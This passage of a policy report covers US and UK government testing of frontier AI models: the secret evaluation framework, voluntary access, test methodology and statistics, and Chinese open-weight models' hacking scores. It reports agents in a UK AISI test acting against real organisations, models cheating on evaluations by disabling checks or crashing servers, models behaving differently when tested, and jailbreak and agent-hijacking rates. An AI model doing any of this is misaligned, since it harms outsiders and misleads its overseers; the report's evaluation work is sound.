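On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official also gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

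White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Staff from the chip company Nvidia also attended, and the participants discussed open-source models, a term people often use for open-weight models. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to companies in the process. The order does not require publication.

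There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. If they leaked, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would become meaningless. Foreign intelligence services could also learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Neither reason applies strongly to the procedure. The government could publish how a company applies, how long each stage lasts, how officials choose partners and whether a company can contest a decision, while keeping every test task classified.

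Keeping the procedure secret also favours the companies that have read it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. An established company can set aside a month in its launch plan and hire staff with the right clearances, while a smaller rival may not know that it needs to do either.

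The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had by then sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The government gave it 132 pages. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been only "very partly" revealed (Marcus, 2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

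Outsiders therefore still lack answers to basic questions. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed several, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which also tests frontier models before release by voluntary arrangement. If US nondisclosure rules prevented a company from showing it a covered model, the US government would lose a second opinion from a better-funded team.

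### Should access stay voluntary?

Voluntary access is quick to arrange. CAISI added three developers with a single announcement, and the White House designed its framework in two months, while Congress was still considering bills to require testing. Officials can also revise an agreement when the technology changes, and NIST said it had drafted the current ones to allow for this. A statute that fixed the tests or the definition of a frontier model could be out of date within a year. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by requiring only access by law and leaving the tests to the agency.

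Trust is probably a better argument for voluntary access. A company that hands over a model without safeguards gives testers something it would never sell, and its engineers can explain odd results that would otherwise take weeks to understand. If access were compulsory, the company's lawyers might provide only what the law required. However, a legal duty would not necessarily end informal help, and the company would still have commercial reasons to want a good result from a government laboratory.

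Voluntary agreements have also survived a change of president, which their critics might not have expected. Trump rescinded Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, but CAISI kept and renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies and both administrations found them useful. But the companies could have left at any time, and the public record does not show what the government conceded to keep them.

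The most obvious objection is that companies can withdraw. A company is most tempted to leave when it expects a bad result, which is when officials most need access. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's guide for clients, that companies outside the framework may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources and becoming trusted partners. These incentives are strongest for companies that want federal business, and weaker for developers that sell mainly to consumers or give their models away.

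Delay is harder to deal with than open refusal because it doesn't look like a breach. A company under pressure from a rival's launch can deliver a model late, keep its release date and say truthfully that it cooperated. The Congressional Research Service says possible gaps in the scheme include reviews that are too short, developers that decline to join and criteria that cover too few models. A guaranteed minimum review period, even ten working days, would help more than a longer maximum, and the companies could agree to one without a statute.

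A company can also choose which version of a model the government tests. It might submit an early version and keep training, so that the released model is more capable than the one tested. Testers can catch this by repeating part of the evaluation after launch, which the 2024 agreements allowed. If the model solved 20 of 100 tasks before release and 45 afterwards, CAISI can ask why. Repeating the tests discourages deception, but the results come too late to help anyone prepare for that release.

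The events of June raise the separate problem that the arrangement may not be voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray warned that the order's procedures could become expectations that companies feel bound to meet, and Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Informal pressure gives companies none of the published criteria, deadlines or ways to appeal that a licensing statute would, and it may also make them less candid. A developer that expects an alarming finding to lead to an export ban has a reason not to look for such findings, or not to share them.

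The government could also rely on private auditors. In the accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the reports. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Auditors could examine internal documents and logs, which CAISI's published terms do not mention. But auditors would normally lack the NSA's classified knowledge, and their reports to a company's board might not reach the officials who protect federal networks.

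The agreements have given the government more access than critics might have feared, including to unreleased models without their safeguards. They are weakest when a company is in a hurry or expects bad results. A narrow law could cover those cases by requiring notice and a minimum period of access before release, without giving officials the power to block a model. It would be most useful for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

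## Running a government evaluation and stating what it shows

Once testers have access to a model, they still have to produce a finding that officials can use. Two recent guides describe parts of that work. In January 2026 CAISI released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which a computer presents and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as covering how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026).

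The guides are most useful for tests that are cheap to repeat. CAISI's draft also covers AI agents, but the network mostly left out agents and studies of how much a model helps people do things they couldn't before. Officials who worry about hacking or weapons need results from those harder tests too.

### Naming the harm and choosing the tasks

An evaluation should start with a decision somebody has to make. Suppose CISA must decide whether to warn water utilities before a company releases a new model. Testers can find out whether the model, working alone, can get from an office computer to the pump controls on a network like those that small utilities run. That question is specific enough to test, unlike whether the model is "dangerous", because it specifies a target and a harm. The answer could also change what CISA does.

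The tasks then have to match the question. NIST warns that people often claim a benchmark measures a broad ability, such as mathematical reasoning, when it measures only accuracy on a set of maths problems. Likewise, a quiz about computer security measures knowledge and a puzzle with one hidden flaw measures a single skill, but a break-in requires many skills in sequence. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a UK AISI study, therefore used simulated networks called cyber ranges, one with a 32-step attack on a company and one with a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. A model with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps would finish the whole attack only 19% of the time if it could not retry.

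Public benchmarks are cheap and make it easy to compare models, but developers may have trained their models on them. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes a comparison of general ability in which CAISI combined nine public benchmarks with a test of its own. CAISI also gets private benchmarks through agreements with outside organisations. In a March presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) named the nonprofits METR and SecureBio among the partners. These benchmarks may not suit an agency that wants to test a system for its own purposes. In August NIST published a draft four-stage method for designing customised assessments, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with one-size-fits-all tests.

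Testers should write down the plan, including the scoring rule, before they receive the model. The International Network considers this best practice. Fixing the plan in advance makes it harder for anyone, including a political superior, to choose the most alarming or most reassuring result afterwards.

### Securing the test environment

Testers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that protects other people's systems and stops the agents from finding the answers elsewhere. Internet access weakens both protections, but real attackers have it, so a test without it may understate what a model can do.

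UK AISI gave priority to realism in a hacking test that went wrong in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' hacking filters. Its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system, and the institute stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no resulting harm, though in several cases only an alert person prevented it. The break-in by OpenAI's agents happened the same month. UK AISI has far more money than CAISI, so a larger budget doesn't by itself prevent such failures.

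Signs of an insecure environment include unexpected network traffic and test records that show the agent working on something outside the task. UK AISI responded with tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. It also added checks that each task has a legitimate solution, because in some runs a faulty instruction had led the agent to conclude there was none.

CAISI had already restricted internet access, mainly to prevent cheating. Under its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from late 2025, models take coding tests offline. In hacking tests, they can install software packages and visit a short list of approved sites. These restrictions make the tests somewhat less realistic, but they also give an agent fewer ways to harm outsiders.

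### Drawing out the model's full ability

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability using prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Testers who enter each task once and record the answer learn what a careless user would get, but a determined attacker would divide the job into parts, give the model a command line and have several copies check one another's work. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists these techniques and cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. A government that elicits poorly could therefore conclude that a model is only as capable as one from an earlier generation.

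An evaluation's result depends heavily on how long testers let the model work, which they usually limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A fixed limit stops the longest tasks first, so a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens. UK AISI has a cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could finish it with a limit below 30 million tokens. In the same research, about 8% of hacking tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and success on software tasks rose by about 25% when the limit went from 1 million to 10 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

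UK AISI's study of multi-step attacks found no level at which more computing stopped helping. Each time the testers multiplied the computing budget by a given factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount. There is therefore no natural budget at which to measure a model's "full ability", and a score means little unless the budget is reported with it. Testers can choose a budget to match the attacker they have in mind, perhaps a few hundred dollars for a lone criminal and far more for a foreign intelligence service.

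Repeated testing on long tasks can be expensive for a small testing body. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt that uses 30 million tokens costs $300, probably less than an expert would charge for 20 hours. But ten attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $300,000. One test of one model would then use 3% of CAISI's annual budget, unless the developer provided the computing for free.

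Weak elicitation usually leaves signs in the transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did. Testers find refusals, broken tools or a model that misunderstood its instructions, all of which count as failures in a simple score. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that UK AISI found refusals and tool faults when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts. A score well below the developer's own is another sign of weak elicitation. Testers can fix the fault and run the task again, or ask the developer whether the copy of the model they are testing is compressed or badly configured.

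Too much adjustment causes the opposite error, an inflated score. If testers try fifty prompts on the same tasks and report the best score, some of the improvement will be luck. The International Network recommends looking closely at two to five tasks first, tuning prompts and settings on another 70–80% of the set, and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final score. Under this rule of thumb, a tester who wants 40 scored tasks would need about 130 to 200 in total.

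### Scoring the attempts and choosing a baseline

A computer can score some tasks exactly, such as finding a secret string of characters hidden on a server, but not a plan to make a toxin. Experts can grade such plans with a written marking scheme, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. They should then have experts grade a sample of the same answers. If the judge passes 30 of 50 answers and the experts pass only 18, the judge is probably rewarding confident writing.

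Testers also need a baseline to interpret a result such as a 32.5% success rate. Officials deciding whether a release changes the threat should compare the new model with the best one already available. If they want to know whether the model could replace a scarce specialist, a comparison with human experts is more useful, as long as the experts have the same tools and a realistic amount of time. For weapons, the best baseline is often a group of people who have only the internet. If they do as well as a group with the model, the model has added little to the danger, even if its answers sound expert.

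Studies with human volunteers are slow, and testers can't ethically ask volunteers to complete the real task when it involves biological or chemical weapons. They have to use a harmless substitute, such as growing a safe microbe, and argue that it needs the same skills. Experts may reasonably disagree about how similar the two tasks are, and testing more volunteers won't resolve that disagreement.

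### Calculating the uncertainty

If a model solves 13 of 40 hacking tasks, its score is 32.5%. On 40 different tasks of the same kind, it might have solved 10 or 17. A common approximation for the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. The square root is 7.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 18% to 47%. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

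With 130 successes on 400 tasks, the score is the same, but the interval narrows to about 28% to 37%. Ten times as many tasks make the interval only about three times narrower, because the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. The approximation fails for scores near 0% or 100%. For example, it gives an interval of zero width to a model that fails all 40 tasks. That result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a model with a true success rate of 7% would fail all 40 about one time in twenty.

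The calculation also assumes that the 40 tasks resemble a random sample from a larger set. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", meaning success on the test questions, from "generalized accuracy", meaning success on the wider population of similar questions. Officials nearly always care about the wider population, because real attacks will target networks other than the testers' simulated one. Running each task ten times gives 400 attempts but still only 40 tasks. If the model got the same result every time it tried a given task, the interval for generalized accuracy would remain 18% to 47%.

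The difference between a score and a baseline carries the uncertainty of both. Suppose 13 of 40 volunteers complete a task with a model's help and 8 of another 40 complete it with only the internet. The difference is 12.5 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +32, so the model might have helped a great deal or slightly hindered them. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 19 points. Testers could then conclude that the model helped, but few agencies can recruit 800 volunteers before a release.

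Repeated attempts also make the score harder to interpret. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But a 10% average across many tasks can come from a model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others. The table shows the share of tasks that each kind of model would solve at least once.

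| Attempts per task | 10% chance on every attempt at every task | Always solves one task in ten, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |

An evaluator who runs each task only once can't distinguish these two models. NIST found a smaller difference of the same kind in real data. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies, but they were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual fallacy questions.

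An attacker who can tell when a break-in has worked, and can keep trying after a failure, needs only one success, so how often a model succeeds at least once in several attempts is the better guide to that threat. But if a hospital uses a model to repair its software, every failure matters. A tool that works 90% of the time gets ten jobs in a row right only 35% of the time. A report that gives only the best of ten attempts doesn't show how reliable the model is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed CAISI to research on the reliability of agents.

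Some official reports already show statistical uncertainty. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a Chinese model, includes a chart with 95% intervals for each model's success at developing attacks. These intervals account only for chance variation. If a model had seen half the answers in training, its score would be too high, and a larger test would narrow the interval around that score without correcting it.

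### What government testers can add

Government testers can use classified knowledge in tests run in a secure setting, which is the main thing they can add to a company's own tests. Companies can hire former weapons scientists, but those employees are not allowed to put classified facts into a company's ordinary tests.

Government evaluators with classified knowledge may give a model's answer a lower or higher score than a company would. For example, a company's grader might compare a model's ten-step procedure for making a chemical weapon with published research and mark it as correct. A government chemist may know from classified work that the seventh step always fails, or that the model has solved a problem that stopped a real weapons programme. Classified knowledge can also help evaluators choose better tasks, because the hardest part of making a weapon may not be the part that the public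 literature discusses most.

CAISI chairs the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce, which brings this knowledge together. In March 2026, NIST listed the other members as the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), the Energy Department, the Defense Department, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce sends its findings to national security agencies. CAISI's staff can run a model while an NSA specialist judges the attack it wrote, so neither agency needs a full team.

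The Energy Department's laboratories can contribute their knowledge of nuclear weapons. The AI Action Plan had included nuclear risks among CAISI's tasks, but in the March presentation NIST described the centre's national security tests as covering hacking, chemistry and biology, and did not mention nuclear weapons. The presentation was short and may not have listed every test.

Secrecy makes the results harder to check. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that by May TRAINS had not disclosed which benchmarks it planned to use. Outside statisticians can't look for errors in a test they have never seen, and a company that learns only that its model "raised concerns" won't know what to fix. As with the procedure under EO 14409, the government could publish the method, the number of tasks and the baseline without revealing the tasks. Cleared experts from an agency that did not run the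 test could review the full test.

### When a test measures the wrong thing

A model can score well by cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how CAISI searched its old transcripts for cases where a model exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how testers had set it up. Some models looked up solutions online or disabled the checks on their code. On an internal test called CVE-Bench, models were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw, but in at least 4.8% of the transcripts they succeeded by crashing the server instead. If a model scored 30% with that rate of cheating, its real score would be about 25%.

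On two other benchmarks, CAISI found cheating in at most 0.3% of transcripts, which is again a lower bound on the true rate. Even a small rate can change which of two closely scoring models ranks first. To find cheating, testers have a second model scan every transcript, and people then review what it flags. CAISI also rewrote its rules, for example by telling models that crashing the server would count as a failure. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute examined for cheating had attempted it, and that staff review transcripts by hand before the institute publishes capability results.

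Training on the test questions also inflates scores. The usual sign is that a model does much better on old public questions than on new private ones of similar difficulty. If it solves 80% of the public set and 50% of the private one, officials should rely on the 50% figure. Testers can limit the problem by keeping questions or answers private, but each private set becomes less secure as more people use it.

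NIST launched a platform in July 2026 to host private tests of this kind. In its road map for the AI Technology Evaluation, NIST (2026) describes how data owners will contribute unpublished datasets and tasks, and developers will volunteer models for testing on them. NIST will publish each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. It hopes to eventually run hundreds of tests, but the platform started with three tests and results from one model. The first tasks use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

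None of these tasks measures hacking or weapons knowledge, and the platform's planned security covers sensitive but unclassified data. For now, the platform is more useful to researchers and agencies choosing an image-analysis tool than to officials worried about a frontier release. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* also cautions users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. Still, few frontier developers would let a rival run such a service, so a neutral government host makes sense.

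Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. When several models score 97% or 98%, the test can no longer rank them or show how much harder a task they could handle. This happened to UK AISI in May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow hacking suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a person 12 hours. The institute could estimate a minimum for how long a task these models could handle, but the upper bound became very uncertain. Testers need harder tasks ready before this happens, and a realistic cyber range takes much longer to build than a quiz.

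Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so testers should report any sign of this next to the score.

### Why a capability score is not a forecast of harm

A capability score describes what a model did on certain tasks under certain conditions. The harm from a release also depends on who gets the model, what they want, whether its safeguards hold and how well their targets defend themselves. A model that solves 60% of hacking tasks but is available to only 20 approved companies may cause less damage than one that solves 20% but that anyone can download. To make a biological weapon, a user would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, which a written test doesn't measure.

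A test can overstate or understate the real risk. Simulated networks often have no staff watching for intruders, so a model that succeeds there may fail against a well-run bank. But criminals can try thousands of targets and need only the weakest, so a low success rate may still produce many victims. Harm can also occur when nobody intends it. The agents in UK AISI's July incident were instructed to solve an exercise, not to attack the public. Measuring how often a model does such things requires a propensity evaluation, which measures what a model tends to do rather than the most it can do.

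A useful finding for the water utilities would therefore include the test conditions. Evaluators might report that, with its safeguards off and 30 million tokens per attempt, the model reached the pump controls on 13 of 40 simulated networks, with a 95% interval of 18% to 47%. They would also report that the best model already on sale reached the controls on 4, and that nobody was defending the networks. CISA could then warn utilities about the weaknesses the new model exploited, but it could not calculate from these figures how many utilities criminals will attack or how many attacks will succeed.

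Information about actual harm has to come from monitoring after release. Kahra, Steed and colleagues (2026) write in a NIST report that this monitoring is needed to confirm that systems work as expected in the real world and to track unforeseen outputs, but that validated methods for it are still at an early stage.

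## Testing foreign models that anyone can download

None of CAISI's five testing agreements is with a Chinese company, and a Chinese developer would have little reason to sign one. CAISI can still test Chinese models because several of China's leading developers release open-weight models that anyone can download. It has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how the centre tests downloadable foreign models. Staff downloaded GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They ran it on cloud servers that CAISI controlled, so Z.ai could not see the questions or change the model during testing. They used the same compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer its own customers. They also repeated two of the company's published tests to check their set-up, since a mistake there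 could have made the model look weaker than it is.

The files contain the finished model but not the training data, the training records or a list of the chips Z.ai used. CAISI also didn't test the models through Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own online services, and it warns that doing so might give different results. A business therefore can't learn from an evaluation of a downloaded model what DeepSeek does with the data employees type into its app.

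A model may repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but testers can't tell from its answers whether an official ordered this or what else the developer does for the state. Officials need secret information to find that out, and to learn about models the developer has not released.

The developer also decides when testing can start. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the files for its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, offered its Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro models online before it published their files. Until the files are published, testers depend on a hosted copy, as ordinary customers do.

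### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The lead varied by subject. In a later table from CAISI, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the problems in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and V3.1 solved 40.0%, but on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, Opus 4 led V3.1 by only 90.2% to 89.0%.

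The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In CAISI's simulation, the diverted agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. If an American company built a product on DeepSeek's model, the company or its customers would be the victims of such attacks. The jailbreak figure is less useful for judging the risk from criminals, because they can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards.

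In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released five weeks earlier. It judged the model the most capable from China so far, but still behind the leading American models. It also called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics, which is slightly harsh given the results in its own table. The two models tied at 40.0% on Cybench, a hacking test, but on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7%. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, higher than any American model in the table.

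### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the choice of tests

The next DeepSeek evaluation, which CAISI (2026) published on 1 May, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved on six of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
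| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Most of the difference between the two assessments comes from the first three rows. DeepSeek had not reported results on those benchmarks, and CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks private, so no developer could have trained a model on them. The bottom three rows are public tests on which all the models score well, so they show little difference between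 the models.

CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which would prevent it from choosing tests because the Chinese model had done badly on them. Its chart contrasting the two sets of results shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro trails, but the full table on the same page shows V4 Pro beating Opus 4.6 on four of the nine. Outsiders can't check PortBench because its tasks are private.

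### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model but before it published the model's files. They tested only hacking. On their main benchmark, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

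ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, CAISI explains, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, then builds the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark has 16 "capability flags", which range from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to running any program the attacker wants. The overall score is the percentage of available flags that the model captures across all 41 flaws, not the share of targets it broke into. If every flaw offered all 16 flags, there would be 656 in total, of which Kimi K3 would have captured about 211 and the average leading American model about 500.

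According to NIST, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's score came entirely from the lower steps. The difference between the models is therefore larger than 32 against 76 for an attacker who needs control of a machine, and smaller for one who only wants to crash a browser.

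The testers also ran Kimi K3 through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that UK AISI uses for its own studies. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, so the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

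NIST calls the results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their evaluations, and they estimated its general hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Small differences in set-up also affect the score. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench in the joint test but 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9, in the CAISI assessment published six days earlier. That difference is probably not just chance.

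Three weeks later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Government testers later found a similar improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as the previous model at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On 17 September CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and found in their own simulated tests that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

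### How a gap in scores becomes a gap in months

CAISI combines different benchmarks with an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as the students. On the scale it uses for its charts, a model with rating R that attempts a task of difficulty D has this chance of success:

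1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its rating, and each additional 400 points of rating multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the May evaluation, CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task of difficulty 800, the three models would succeed about 50%, 76% and 93% of the time, respectively.

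To express a Chinese model's lag in months, CAISI plots the ratings of the leading American models by release date, fits a line through them and finds the date when the line reached the Chinese model's rating. The lag therefore depends on how fast the American models are improving. Suppose a Chinese model is 320 points behind and the leading American models are gaining 40 points a month, which puts it eight months behind. If a year later the American models are gaining 100 points a month and the newest Chinese model is 500 points behind, the lag has shrunk to five months even though the difference in ability has grown. On any given task, the American model's odds of success have risen from about 6 times the Chinese model's to about 18 times.

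Something similar happened with GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a model only four months older. But Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in between, and it scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. A defender who heard only about the four-month gap would underestimate the American lead, but the scores alone might suggest that it will last for years.

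UK AISI made its first public estimate of the gap in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that test specific skills, and also tested them on its simulated networks. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model that stops halfway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job.

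The table lists these estimates, with UK AISI's December result for Kimi K3.1 Pro in the last row. Each gap is the approximate time between the two models' releases.

| Open-weight model | Who tested it, and on what | Closed model it matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, on benchmarks it chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
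| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects combined | GPT-5 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI, simulated networks | Mythos 5 | 4.5 |

Any single figure for the gap between the US and China therefore depends on the choice of tests, which can change it from two months to eight. Most of these figures also measure only one kind of ability. UK AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, and the gap in biology, for example, could be quite different.

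### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with Mythos 5

UK AISI said in July that its estimate of the gap in months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. In December it reported that one had. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that Moonshot's new model matched Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks, and that the gap has "broadly held".

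One network belonged to a small company that followed basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version that started from outside the network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. Neither model broke into the hardest network, which had no planted weaknesses, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every completed run.

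With so few attempts, "comparable" is imprecise. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three or fewer times in ten attempts about 17% of the time, so either model could be considerably better than it looked. UK AISI acknowledges it can't rule out modest differences, and it did not test the skill that ExploitBench measures.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing hacking material from its training data. This cut its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks in UK AISI's tests, so the testers had no safeguards to work around.

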